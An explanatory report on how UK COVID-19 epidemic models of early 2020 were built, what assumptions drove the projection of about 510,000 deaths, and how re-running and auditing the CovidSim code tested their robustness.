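# COVID-19 Epidemic Models Under Policy Pressure: How Robust They Proved, and What That Means for Models of AI Risk

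## How an epidemic model turns assumptions into a death toll

An epidemic model describes mathematically how an infection spreads through a population. A modeller supplies estimates of how easily the infection passes between people, how long they remain infectious and how often it kills them, and the model projects infections, hospital admissions or deaths over time. British modellers had already used such models for HIV, foot-and-mouth disease and the 2009 influenza pandemic, as Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues (2021) recount in *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*. A complex model commonly takes six months or even several years to develop, but in early 2020 modellers came under new pressure and produced results within days for governments deciding whether to close schools and keep whole populations at home.

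On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), at Imperial College London, published the best-known result, *Report 9*. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the epidemic. Other researchers have since examined that projection and its rivals in many ways, and their findings bear on the fast, fragile models that people now use to judge risks from artificial intelligence. Following their checks requires a few quantities and one short calculation, which also gives the approximate scale of the 510,000 figure.

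### The basic equations

The simplest model in wide use is the SIR model of Kermack and McKendrick. It divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), those who are infectious (I) and those who have recovered (R), and three equations describe how the numbers change from day to day:

dS/dt = −β·S·I/N

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − γ·I

dR/dt = γ·I

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect each day if everybody were still susceptible. Only a share S/N is susceptible, so each infectious person infects β·S/N people a day, and all I infectious people together infect β·S·I/N. These newly infected people move from the susceptible group to the infectious group. The recovery rate γ is the share of infectious people who stop being infectious each day, so if the infectious period lasts five days on average, γ is 1/5. The "recovered" group includes the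 dead because they, like the immune, don't pass the infection on.

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and nobody has changed behaviour. It equals β/γ, the number of infections one person causes per day multiplied by the number of days that person is infectious. (The R here is not the R that stands for the recovered group.) The effective reproduction number, Rt, is the same average at time t, given the immunity, behaviour and policy at that time. An epidemic grows while Rt is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. If behaviour stays constant, Rt is R0·S/N, which falls to 1 once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune. For an R0 of 2.4, the central value in Report 9, that share is 58%.

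An epidemic can grow much faster when Rt is above the threshold of 1 than it shrinks when Rt is below it. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues give an example from the debate about relaxing restrictions at Christmas 2020. If Rt is 2 without social distancing and 0.8 under lockdown, it is 1.0 above the threshold in the first case and only 0.2 below it in the second. The speed of growth or decline depends on this distance, so each day of relaxation takes five days of lockdown to undo.

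How fast all this happens depends on the generation time, the average interval between a person's own infection and the infections that person causes. The Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) gives the daily growth rate r in the early phase as approximately (R0 − 1) divided by the generation time, and the doubling time as ln(2)/r. With an R0 of 2.4 and a generation time of 6.5 days, again the values in Report 9, infections double every 3.2 days. This result depends heavily on the approximation. If everyone passed the infection on exactly 6.5 days after catching it, the growth rate would be ln(R0) divided by the generation time, and the same two inputs would give a doubling time of 5.1 days. In retrospect, the Royal Society put the doubling time of UK cases before the March 2020 lockdown at 3 to 4 days. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues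 point out that, at a doubling time of three days, a country that doubled its hospital beds overnight would gain three days.

The three equations do not include deaths, so modelers calculate them by multiplying infections by the infection fatality ratio (IFR), the share of all infected people, detected or not, who die. Health authorities count reported cases rather than infections, so early in an outbreak modelers have to estimate the IFR from indirect evidence.

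### From a reproduction number to half a million deaths

How many people does an uncontrolled epidemic infect before it burns out? The SIR equations give an exact answer, and the derivation in *The impact of spatial and social structure on an SIR epidemic* needs only one trick. Consider the quantity S·exp(R0·R/N). As the epidemic proceeds S falls and R rises, and the equations make the two effects cancel exactly, so the quantity never changes. At the start nobody has recovered and nearly everyone is susceptible, so it equals N. At the end nobody is infectious, and everyone is either recovered or still susceptible. Write z for the share of the population that has caught the infection by then. The number still susceptible is N·(1 − z), which gives (1 − z)·exp(R0·z) = 1, or

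z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

This is the final-size relation. Each of the z·N people who catch the infection makes R0 contacts that could transmit it, so the average member of the population receives R0·z such contacts. If these contacts fall at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−R0·z), which equals 1 − z, the share of people who are never infected.

The equation can't be solved for z with ordinary algebra, but repeated substitution finds it quickly. For R0 = 2.4, a starting guess of z = 1 on the right-hand side gives 0.909. Substituting that value gives 0.887, the next step gives 0.881, and the results settle at 0.879, so about 88% of the population catches the infection. This is well above the 58% at which the number of infectious people starts to fall, because many people are still infectious at that point and continue to infect others as their number declines.

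The relation does not include the generation time, so a slow epidemic infects as many people as a fast one with the same R0. Superspreading, in which a few people cause most of the transmission, also makes no difference to z as long as everyone is equally susceptible. However, *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* (Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) shows that it does affect the chance that an imported case starts an epidemic. Even R0 affects z fairly weakly, since increasing it from 2.0 to 2.6 raises z only from 80% to about 90%.

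Ferguson and colleagues had 81% of the population infected at the same R0 of 2.4. Their simulation placed people in households, schools and workplaces, which probably explains most of the difference from the SIR model, where everybody mixes with everybody. An infectious person at home keeps meeting the same few relatives, and contacts with those who have already caught the virus cause no new infections. R0 is also harder to define once a model has age groups or geography, as *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* discusses, so 2.4 in one model need not mean quite the same as 2.4 in another.

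The death toll can now be calculated by multiplication. If 81% of a population of about 66 million is infected, there are 53 million infections, and the IFR of 0.9% that Ferguson and colleagues used gives roughly 480,000 deaths. The simple model's 88% gives about 520,000. The published figure of 510,000 lies between the two, and an IFR of 0.95% would raise the lower estimate almost to that figure. The half-million estimate therefore did not depend on the simulation, although the simulation was necessary for comparing policies.

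The UK government's advisers had the simple version first. SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which drew experts from several fields, first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020. SPI-M-O, the committee of infectious-disease modellers that reported to SAGE, first met about the virus on 27 January. In February, Julia Gog and Déirdre Hollingsworth presented final-size calculations to SAGE. They later argued in *Epidemic interventions* (2021) that such classic results are valuable benchmarks for the output of more complex models.

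The multiplication leaves out people's reaction to the deaths around them. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted four models to deaths in 20 US locations between March and July 2020. One held the transmission rate β constant. In the other three, β fell as daily deaths rose, in one version as β0·exp(−ζ × daily deaths), where β0 is the rate before anyone reacts and ζ measures how strongly people react. The models with a reaction fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places, though the fitted ζ cannot separate private caution from the stay-at-home orders in force in the same months. The researchers also prove that, for any given R0, a model of this class without the reaction overstates the final number of infections. Ferguson and colleagues themselves called the absence of any control measures or spontaneous change in behavior "unlikely".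 Their figure also left out extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, which would have raised it.

### Three families of model

Compartmental models are the SIR equations and extensions of them. They take a few rates and a starting number of infections and produce smooth curves. The most common extension, the SEIR model, adds a compartment for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet transmit it, and most of the mathematical work on COVID-19 is based on variants of it. Such models run in moments, and a reader can trace how each input affects the result. But they treat everyone in a compartment as alike, so a modeller who wants to study school closures has to add compartments for children and their contacts.

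An individual-based model tracks simulated people one by one. Ferguson and colleagues used census data to assign ages and households, and data on class sizes, workplaces and commuting distances to decide whom each person could meet. About a third of transmission then took place in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and the rest in the wider community. The model produces a simulated epidemic for each policy, including deaths and hospital beds needed, so researchers can compare closing schools with isolating cases. It also needs far more inputs than a simpler model, and some of them rest on judgement. For instance, nobody had measured what share of British households would comply with a 14-day quarantine, so Ferguson and colleagues assumed half.

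Statistical curve-fitting extends the curve of past cases or deaths into the future, with little or no account of how people infect one another. Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) give a minimal example in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, in which cases on day t equal the initial number multiplied by 2 to the power t/d, where d is the doubling time. They recommend it for the early weeks of an outbreak and consider its projections generally unreliable beyond two weeks. Such a curve can be quick and useful, but it has no term for contacts between people, so it cannot show what a new restriction would do.

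### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast describes what will probably happen, while a scenario projection describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. Brouwer and colleagues regard mechanistic models, in which infections arise from explicit rules of transmission, as very good at scenarios but "notoriously poor" at forecasting, because real situations soon depart from the assumptions. The figure of 510,000 deaths comes from a scenario. A "reasonable worst case" is also a scenario, for which modellers choose pessimistic but plausible inputs so that hospitals and other services can prepare.

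British officials relied heavily on this distinction. The government's guidance, *Introduction to epidemiological modelling, October 2021* (2021), says that even SPI-M-O's regular medium-term projections were not forecasts. These projections extended the latest trends in admissions and deaths on the assumption that policy and behaviour would not change. A companion document, *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), adds that it is misleading to compare a scenario without government intervention with what happened after the government intervened.

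It is right that the smaller number of deaths under lockdown does not refute the figure of 510,000. But the same argument rules out the most obvious test of a model, comparing its results with what happened, whenever a scenario's conditions never occur. Researchers can still score a trend projection much as they would a forecast if little changes over the few weeks it covers. For a longer scenario, they can check whether the assumed conditions included anything close to the real ones, or rerun the model with the conditions that did occur.

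### What it means for a model to hold up

Critics and defenders of the COVID-19 models often misunderstood each other because they judged the models by different standards. Reproducibility means that the same code and inputs give the same results when someone else runs them. This checks the software and record-keeping, but a reproducible model can still be wrong about the world. Validation compares a model's output with what happened. Robustness is the degree to which a conclusion survives reasonable changes to the inputs, structure or scenario. It depends as much on the conclusion as on the model, so "hundreds of thousands would die" is much more robust than "510,000 would die".

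Parametric uncertainty is doubt about the input numbers. Ferguson and colleagues gave a 95% credible interval for the IFR of 0.4% to 1.4%, and varying only the IFR across that range in the multiplication above gives a toll of about 210,000 to 750,000. More data do not always reduce this uncertainty. Brouwer and colleagues show that a large population at risk with few infections reported produces the same curve of cases as a small population with many reported, so a model can fit the case counts perfectly without determining the true number of infections. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, such as whether people mix at random or react to deaths. If the form is wrong, an interval that reflects only doubt about the input numbers will be too narrow. Scenario uncertainty concerns the conditions under which the model is run, above all what governments will do.

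Researchers and officials later tested the models in most of these respects. Some re-ran and audited the code. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released *CovidSim Report 9*, a set of files for regenerating the tables of Report 9, and CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent person runs the code behind a publication, certified them. Others varied the inputs, fitted rival models to the same data, scored forecasts against later deaths, pooled many models into an ensemble, or compared long-range scenarios with what happened. Public inquiries examined how ministers and advisers had used the results, and in October 2023 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry took an extract of Report 9 into evidence.

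## The projections of March 2020 and how they were built

Ferguson and colleagues modelled COVID-19 by adapting a simulation that Ferguson had used between 2004 and 2008 to study how governments might contain or slow a lethal influenza pandemic. *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023), submitted to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes the changes his group made between January and March 2020. The influenza version had counted only infections and symptomatic cases, because nobody could know how lethal a future virus would be. Civil servants used the government's planning assumptions to convert those counts into deaths and hospital patients. The main addition in 2020 was a detailed representation of severe illness, which gives each infected person an age-dependent chance of needing a hospital bed, needing intensive care or dying.

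The simulation divides a map of Great Britain into cells one kilometre square and uses population data to fill them with simulated households, schools and workplaces. A "gravity" model fitted to commuting data determines how far people move. In this model, travel between two places increases with their populations and decreases with distance.

Ferguson defends the reuse of influenza code by arguing that respiratory viruses spread through the same kinds of contact, so their models can share data on who meets whom. This is reasonable, but some assumptions based on influenza came with the code. The researchers set contacts per head in schools at twice the level elsewhere because that value reproduced the share of children infected in past influenza pandemics. With such settings, about a third of transmission in the model occurred in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third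 in the wider community. This split agreed with surveys of social contacts, but nobody had yet measured where the new virus spread. Children under 14 later turned out to be less susceptible than adults to the first variant, and Ferguson accepts that the model probably overestimated the effect of closing schools.

The researchers started the simulated epidemic by introducing infections from early January, in numbers that doubled every five days. They adjusted these numbers until the simulated deaths in Great Britain matched the 20 reported by 14 March. This calibration sets the timing of the simulated epidemic and has little effect on its final size. But Britain was testing few people at the time, and data from 16 March onwards showed that the real epidemic was substantially further advanced than the simulated one.

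### Where the numbers came from

Some inputs had much more evidence behind them than others. In the table, a value is "estimated" if researchers derived it from data on the new virus, "borrowed" if they took it from other viruses, and "judged" if clinicians or modellers chose it as plausible.

| Input | Value in Report 9 | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4, with runs from 2.0 to 2.6 | Early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan | Estimated |
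| Incubation period | 5.1 days | Records of early cases | Estimated |
| Mean generation time | 6.5 days | An assumed curve of infectiousness, starting 12 hours before symptoms | Partly judged |
| Infectiousness without symptoms | Two-thirds of that with symptoms | Assumption | Judged |
| Reinfection | None in the short term | Seasonal coronaviruses, through a personal communication | Borrowed |
| IFR | 0.9% (0.4% to 1.4%) | Chinese deaths and tests on repatriation flights, adjusted to British ages | Estimated |
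| Infections leading to hospital | 4.4% | Chinese data, scaled to the rates expected among Britons over 80 | Estimated, then judged |
| Hospital patients needing critical care | 30% | Early reports from the UK, China and Italy, through a personal communication | Judged |
| Critical care patients who die | 50% | Expert clinical opinion | Judged |
| Compliance with case isolation, household quarantine and distancing of over-70s | 70%, 50% and 75% | Assumption | Judged |

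Estimating R0 from the growth of cases in Wuhan requires assuming a generation time. In January Ferguson's group tried means of 8.4 days, as for SARS, and 6.7 days, and concluded that R0 was most likely between 2 and 3. In the finished simulation, infections doubled every 5 days at an R0 of 2.0 and every 3.8 days at an R0 of 2.6. Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, put the British doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days, at the fast end of that range. His group's later estimates of R0 from hospital data were about 2.8 to 3, above every value in Report 9. The error matters little for the size of an uncontrolled epidemic, because the final-size relation gives 94% infected at an R0 of 3 and 88% at 2.4. It matters more for stopping the epidemic, because a higher R0 requires a larger cut in contacts.

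The IFR was harder to estimate because official Chinese counts missed most mild infections. Between 29 January and 8 February, twelve flights took foreign citizens home from Wuhan, and health authorities tested everyone on board, with or without symptoms. From the share who tested positive, Ferguson's group estimated that about 1% of people in Wuhan carried the virus at the peak. Assuming that an infected person tests positive for 14 days, the group converted this prevalence into daily new infections and estimated that the official count included only one in 19 of them (uncertainty range one in 10 to one in 35). Dividing the 18% fatality ratio among reported cases by 19 gives just over 0.9%, and the group's first published range was 0.8% to 0.9%. More data lowered the estimate for China to 0.7%, and adjusting for Britain's older population raised it to 0.9% again.

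The result depends on people testing positive for 14 days. If they had tested positive for only seven, the same prevalence would have meant twice as many infections a day and half the IFR. Still, the estimate of 0.9% held up well and was, if anything, slightly low. A later antibody survey in England gave 0.9% excluding care home deaths and 1.43% including them, and the other first-wave estimates that Ferguson cites range from 1.07% to 1.57%.

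The hospital inputs were less certain. On 1 March, NHS leaders, clinicians and modellers met at Imperial and agreed on a worst case in which 8% of infections led to hospital admission. Clinicians there suggested that 15% of those patients would need intensive care. By 14 March the admission figure had fallen to 4.4%, and the intensive care figure had risen to 30% after clinical reports from Italy and discussions with NHS England. Report 9 overestimated the need for intensive care beds, because about 3% of infections in the first wave led to hospital admission and patients typically spent much less time in intensive care than the ten days assumed. Ferguson suggests that rationing of intensive care in March and April may explain part of the gap.

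The model's assumptions about compliance were guesses. In a paper for SAGE dated 25 February, which used the same simulation, Ferguson's group wrote that, except for school closure, "we do not have reliable estimates of the impact of these policies", and added, "Plausible values have been selected." Ferguson has described how he chose one of these values, the effect of closing pubs, restaurants and other venues. After a quick search for studies of how people spend their time, he estimated that these venues account for 5.3% of the hours people spend outside home, school and work. He then judged an hour there to be three times as risky as an hour of other activities, which gives a 16% reduction in community transmission. He kept no record of the studies, but a later analysis by Public Health England gave the 16% some support.

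### Five measures and two strategies

Ferguson and colleagues tested five main measures, alone and in combination. Most of them move some contacts from one place to another as well as preventing contacts:

- **Case isolation:** People with symptoms stay at home for seven days and reduce their contacts outside the household by 75%.
- **Household quarantine:** Everyone who lives with a symptomatic person stays at home for 14 days. Their contacts in the community fall by 75%, while contacts within the household double.
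- **Social distancing of over-70s:** They halve their contacts at work and reduce other outside contacts by 75%, but have 25% more contacts at home.
- **Social distancing of the whole population:** Contacts outside home, school and work fall by 75% and workplace contacts by 25%, while contacts at home rise by 25%. There is no separate allowance for people who ignore the policy.
- **Closure of schools and universities:** All schools and three-quarters of universities close. Contacts at home rise by 50% for the families of pupils and students, and contacts in the community rise by 25%.

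The strictest package in Report 9 combined distancing of the whole population with case isolation, quarantine and closures. Most people would still have gone to work under it, so the report did not model a lockdown. Ferguson considers the package closer to what the Prime Minister announced between 16 and 20 March than to the stay-at-home order of 23 March.

A government could use such measures for either suppression or mitigation. Suppression reduces Rt below 1, which at an R0 of 2.4 means preventing at least 58% of transmission. Because most people remain susceptible, the epidemic returns if the measures end before a vaccine arrives. Mitigation slows the spread without reducing Rt below 1. The epidemic continues until enough people are immune to end it, but it has a lower peak and infects somewhat fewer people in total.

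Suppression works best when it starts as early as possible, whereas mitigation has to cover the months around the peak. Before March 2020, British pandemic planning had considered only mitigation.

### Deaths and hospital demand under each strategy

In the simulations, an uncontrolled epidemic killed 510,000 people in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Daily deaths peaked after about three months, and demand for critical care beds reached more than 30 times the supply in both countries.

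Ferguson and colleagues compared packages of mitigation measures, most of which stayed in force for three months. The package that saved the most lives combined case isolation, household quarantine and distancing of the over-70s, which continued for a fourth month. It halved projected deaths in Great Britain to about 258,000. Ferguson and colleagues rounded this to 250,000 in their text, while *Covid-19*, a BMJ news article (Mahase, 2020), gave 260,000. Projected deaths in the United States were still 1.1 to 1.2 million with mitigation.

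Stricter packages led to more projected deaths over the same period. Replacing distancing of the over-70s with distancing of the whole population resulted in 415,000 to 443,000 projected deaths, depending on when the measures began. Adding school closure to the best package raised its toll to around 350,000. Deaths rose because the measures lasted only three months. A package that prevents most transmission leaves most people susceptible when it ends, and a large epidemic follows without any protection for the elderly. The figure of 250,000 is therefore the lowest toll among temporary policies of a fixed length.

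Even this package left hospitals overwhelmed. It reduced peak demand for critical care by two-thirds, to about 60,000 beds, but that was still twelve times the roughly 5,000 beds Great Britain could provide after emergency expansion. The better-known figure of "at least 8-fold" refers to the more optimistic of the researchers' assumptions about critical care. The gap was so large that the hospital inputs could have been considerably wrong without changing the conclusion.

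Ferguson and colleagues simulated suppression over two years. Population-wide distancing, and school closure where the package of measures included it, started when weekly new intensive care cases passed a threshold and stopped when they fell to a quarter of it. Deaths were far lower than under mitigation, though they varied widely with R0, the package and the threshold. At an R0 of 2.4, distancing had to be in force at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine was available, which the researchers thought could take 18 months or more. They concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

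### What Report 9 left out

The researchers stated the main omissions. They thought it "highly likely that there would be significant spontaneous changes in population behaviour" even without government orders, but their simulation did not include these changes. They also wrote that they "do not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy".

The second omission makes the word "viable" awkward. Ferguson told the Inquiry that it meant a policy that met the government's goal, by then explicit, of keeping demand within NHS capacity. The simulation could show which policies met that goal, but not whether meeting it was worth the social and economic harm. Someone who gave more weight to the harm from long restrictions could accept every number in the report and still reject its conclusion. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledged that the social and economic effects would be "profound"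 and that suppression might not succeed in the long term.

Steven Riley, a co-author of Report 9, did include spontaneous behaviour in a separate paper, which SPI-M-O discussed on 11 March. He assumed that people would reduce their contacts once the epidemic overwhelmed hospitals, and that the IFR would rise four- or fivefold where treatment ran out. In his model, the epidemic lasted up to 18 months and killed between 400,000 and 1.7 million people. Ferguson thought the added assumptions were hard to defend in detail. He also points out that Bulgaria, after lifting most restrictions, lost 0.25% of its population in November and December 2020 alone, which does not look like an epidemic that cautious behaviour had stretched over many months. But Riley's range of deaths shows how little anyone knew about the combined effect of public caution and overcrowded hospitals.

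Scientists outside the group responded mostly favourably. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis Report 9*, Ian Hall of the University of Nottingham called the assumptions reasonable given the data, but warned that the fatality estimates could be too high if many infections caused no symptoms. Stephen Griffin of the University of Leeds noted that little evidence showed children spread the virus as readily as adults. Neither could have checked the program, since Imperial released the code only in April.

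### Two estimates from early March

The half-million figure predates Report 9 by two weeks. Imperial College London's *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020), a set of tables dated 2 March, gave 488,000 deaths without any measures, assuming an R0 of 2.4 and an IFR of 1%. The tables do not name an area, but the accompanying chart of the same scenario is labelled "England".

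Most of the assumptions about behaviour were the same as in Report 9 or close to it. The tables assumed 65% compliance with case isolation instead of 70%, and distancing for people over 65 instead of over 70. The larger difference was that they left out distancing of the whole population, which the group's paper of 25 February had included. SAGE had responded to that paper by asking for options that would flatten the peak without causing a second one. Even with all five measures in the tables, including the closure of pubs and restaurants, the projection was 305,000 deaths.

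On 2 March, the figure of 488,000 deaths was a "reasonable worst case". Two weeks later, Ferguson and colleagues predicted a similar number for an uncontrolled epidemic, using the same R0 and a slightly lower IFR. Ferguson says he had told SAGE several times that an IFR of about 1% was likely, not just a pessimistic assumption.

Projected peak demand for critical care changed more, from 101,000 beds to about 180,000. Ferguson and colleagues attributed the increase to new evidence from Italy and the UK. The estimated share of hospital patients needing critical care doubled, but this cannot explain the whole increase, because the estimated share of infected people needing hospital care almost halved. Together, these changes raised the share of infected people needing critical care only from 1.2% to 1.3%. Longer stays, or a change in coverage from England to Great Britain, may account for much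 of the rest.

A second group, at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), reported to SAGE at the same time. *The effect of social distance measures on deaths and peak demand* (Davies et al., 2020), a brief dated 3 March 2020 and now an Inquiry exhibit, projected 570,000 deaths in England without any measures, with a range of 150,000 to 1,200,000. Nick Davies, Adam Kucharski, Rosalind Eggo and John Edmunds used a simpler model that divides the population by age, fitted it to the growth of the epidemic in Wuhan and ran it for Birmingham. They then multiplied the results by about 51, the ratio of England's population to Birmingham's. This scaling makes every part of England peak in the same week, so it probably overstates England's peak demand for beds.

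The LSHTM group's central figure is about 1% of England's population, compared with about 0.8% of Great Britain's in Report 9. The width of the range is more informative, because its upper end exceeds 2% of the population. No epidemic could produce that at an IFR of 1%, so the simulated epidemics must have differed in how deadly they were as well as in how far they spread. Report 9 gave no such range for its estimate of 510,000 deaths. In the LSHTM simulations, combining school closure, distancing, protection of the elderly and home isolation reduced the central figure to 290,000, but the range of 56,000 to 900,000 overlapped heavily with the range without intervention. Even these results used the group's optimistic assumptions about what the measures would achieve.

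The two groups had separate code and different kinds of model, so their agreement is some evidence that neither result came from a programming error or from the details of simulated households. It is much weaker evidence that the inputs were right, because the groups shared sources. Both relied on the early epidemic in Wuhan for transmission. For severity, Davies and colleagues used the agreed worst-case figures. The meeting of 1 March, which Edmunds and Kucharski attended, had based the fatality figures on Imperial's estimates. LSHTM's separate estimate of the IFR, from the outbreak on the cruise ship Diamond Princess, was 0.5%, and using it would have roughly halved the projected deaths.

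## What re-running and auditing the code showed

The agreement between the Imperial and LSHTM groups made a gross programming error unlikely, but nobody outside Imperial could check in March 2020 because Ferguson's group had published Report 9 without its code. According to The Spectator Australia, Ferguson said the code was largely undocumented and would make little sense to outsiders. Opponents of the lockdown soon argued that the government had relied on faulty software.

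### From a private program to a public one

Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford, reviewed the dispute in a blog post for Communications of the ACM. He estimates that the original program had about 15,000 lines, adapted from several decades of earlier models and reportedly kept in a single file. Imperial did not publish this version. Engineers from Microsoft and GitHub, a website where programmers share code, helped rework it, and Imperial released the result, *CovidSim*, in April. *CovidSim*'s developers, at the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis, also credit John Carmack, a video game programmer. In October, Rice, Wynne and colleagues noted in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020) that Imperial had still not released the original. Critics who examined the public code therefore saw a revised version, in which the engineers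 had already fixed some faults and might have introduced others.

According to Wooldridge, Ferguson's defence was that careful software engineering would have delayed the report. Ferguson later estimated that locking down one week earlier might have saved 20,000 lives, so even a short delay could have led to more deaths. This defence is good for March 2020 but weaker for the years before, when the group was already using the influenza version and could have documented it. Good practice also doesn't always take long. *Python vs. the pandemic* describes how the developers of Covasim, another simulation of individual people, built it in a few weeks with mostly standard software libraries. However, a program written from scratch that spring lacked the record of earlier use that Imperial's code had.

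### The engineers' objections

On 6 May, a programmer using the pseudonym Sue Denim attacked the released code in *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (Denim, 2020), published on Lockdown Sceptics, a website opposed to the lockdown. Denim claimed 30 years of experience, including eight at Google, and made three main complaints.

Denim's first criticism was that the program could give different results from identical inputs. The second was that it lacked working regression tests, which automatically run a program after every change and compare its output with the expected output. The developers had written on 4 April that they had not had time to devise a test that would tolerate small variations without letting the results drift. The third was that much of the code consisted of formulas with no stated purpose. For example, a calculation of transmission in "places" left out hotels, with no comment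 explaining why. Denim concluded that journals should retract all papers based on the code and that governments should stop funding academic epidemiology.

Wooldridge lists further complaints from other critics. Some thought that C, the language most of the program was written in, was a poor choice for simulating people. A more serious criticism was that the programmers had embedded assumptions in the code, so readers had to work them out from the program before they could question them.

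Newspapers took up the criticism within days. The Sunday Telegraph's *Imperial's programming could go down as the most devastating software mistake* (2020) suggested that the code might prove worse than the error that destroyed NASA's Mariner 1 spacecraft in 1962. A statement printed with the article replied that "epidemiology is not a branch of computer science" and that the case for lockdown rested on a highly transmissible virus with an infection fatality rate above 0.5%. This reply is sound for the projection of half a million deaths, which did not depend on the simulation, but it is weaker for the comparison of policies because the simulation produced those results.

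Carmack was much less critical than Denim. In an April comment reproduced in Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, he wrote that the code had done "a lot better" under automated analysis than much modern code. The bugs he and others fixed were generally in parts of the program that the runs did not use. Carmack had spent several weeks on the code and probably saw more of the older version than Denim did. But he was also a contributor, and Imperial chose to publish his remarks.

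### How one seed produced two epidemics

CovidSim uses chance to decide whether a contact passes on the infection. Its random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so if the program also uses the numbers in the same order, it reproduces the same epidemic, down to the individual infections.

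Denim's main example of a failure came from researchers at Edinburgh University who were testing the released code. Before simulating an epidemic, the program builds a network that determines which simulated people can meet. To save time, it can store this network in a file and load it in later runs. According to a newspaper report copied into the forum thread *Corona virus* (2020), the Edinburgh researchers did two runs that were identical except that the second reused the network file from the first. Denim reports that the results differed by about 80,000 deaths after 80 days.

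The developers first replied that they knew of "some small non-determinisms" and had historically considered them acceptable in a model based on chance. They advised the researchers to run the program on a single processor core. The difference remained, and the developers then found and fixed a bug. Building the network uses random numbers but loading it from a file does not, so the two simulated epidemics started at different points in the random number sequence. An earlier version had avoided this by switching to a second pair of seeds once the network was ready, but a later change had removed that step and nobody had noticed.

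Another programmer, Holsti (2020), pointed out in an online forum that this was an error but not non-determinism. Each way of running the program used the random numbers differently, so the second run was in effect a run with another seed. This fits the developers' explanation of their fix, so Denim was right about the bug but wrong to treat it as proof that the outputs were arbitrary. The bug also illustrates Denim's point about testing, because a regression test could have caught the mistake when the developers made it.

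The difference of 80,000 deaths may reflect little more than timing, even though it seems too large to be chance. If two epidemics both double every 3.8 to 5 days, as in Report 9, and one runs five days ahead, it will have caused 2 to 2.5 times as many deaths as the other on any given date while both are growing at that rate, even if they end with the same total.

### When chance matters

A modeller would need to average several runs even if the code had no bugs. Early in an epidemic, when few people are infected, a handful of chance events can bring the peak forward or delay it. Each seed produces one epidemic consistent with the inputs, and the real epidemic is one of many possibilities. Running many seeds shows how much the outcome can vary through chance alone.

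Rice and colleagues, who also worked at Edinburgh, measured this variation in CovidSim. Between runs with different seeds, total deaths and demand for intensive care beds varied by around 5%, and the date of the peak varied by around five days. They considered the timing more important, and for hospitals it is, because the number of patients can double in five days. For individual towns the timing varied by months, and different towns had outbreaks in different runs. The model therefore gave fairly consistent results for the national epidemic, but it could not predict when a particular town would have an outbreak.

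If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If we take the 5% as σ, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.6%. Imperial College London acknowledges that each result in Report 9 came from a single simulation, so averaging did not reduce the random variation in those results.

This matters most when the aim is to compare policies. If X and Y are the deaths under two policies, the variance of the difference between them is

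Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y)

Modellers often use the same seed for both policies to reduce the noise in the comparison, but the gain tends to be small. If chance affected both runs alike, the covariance would be large and much of the noise would cancel out. However, the first event that differs between the runs changes which random numbers later events receive, and the two epidemics soon have little in common. With no covariance, two single runs that each vary by 5% will typically differ by about 7% through chance.

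The differences in Report 9's main comparisons are well outside this range. For instance, adding school closure to the best mitigation package raised projected deaths by more than a third. But under mitigation with distancing of the whole population, the highest and lowest death tolls for different starting dates differed by only 7%. Chance could account for much of that difference, so it would have been unwise to choose a starting date based on it.

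Non-repeatability is therefore fairly harmless when it only replaces one random epidemic with another. It is more harmful during development, because a programmer who cannot repeat a run cannot easily tell whether a code change has altered the results by mistake. It is also dangerous if the bug behind it pushes the results in one direction, for instance by losing some infections when several processor cores update the same count. Averaging over many runs reduces random scatter but does not remove this bias. In their first reply to the Edinburgh researchers, the developers did not distinguish random variation from bias. They could have done so by running many seeds both ways and comparing the averages.

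### The CODECHECK certificate

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, co-founded the code-checking scheme CODECHECK in 2019. Under the procedure Nüst and Eglen (2021) describe in *CODECHECK*, a checker follows the researchers' instructions, asks them for help if something fails and tries again until the code works or proves impossible to reproduce. The checker then writes a certificate that describes the runs and includes the outputs. Most checks take two to five hours, not counting the time the code takes to run.

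CODECHECK (2020) published Eglen's certificate for Report 9 on 29 May, and it became widely known in June. Eglen ran the public CovidSim because the original was not available. Ferguson supplied two scripts that condensed the results of all the runs into summary files, and Eglen's files were identical to Ferguson's. This shows that someone else could repeat Imperial's results on another computer with the new code, which some of Denim's readers must have thought impossible.

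Eglen also compared the new results with the figures in Report 9. Most differed by less than 5%, and the trends were the same. Imperial College London attributes the differences to a slightly different population file, the use of ten-run averages instead of single runs, and changes that had made the program deterministic. The relative differences were probably largest where projected deaths were low. In one scenario of strict suppression at an R0 of 2.4, Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths and the new version averaged 9,500, about 9% more. That would not have changed anyone's choice between suppression and mitigation, since projected deaths under mitigation were in the hundreds of thousands.

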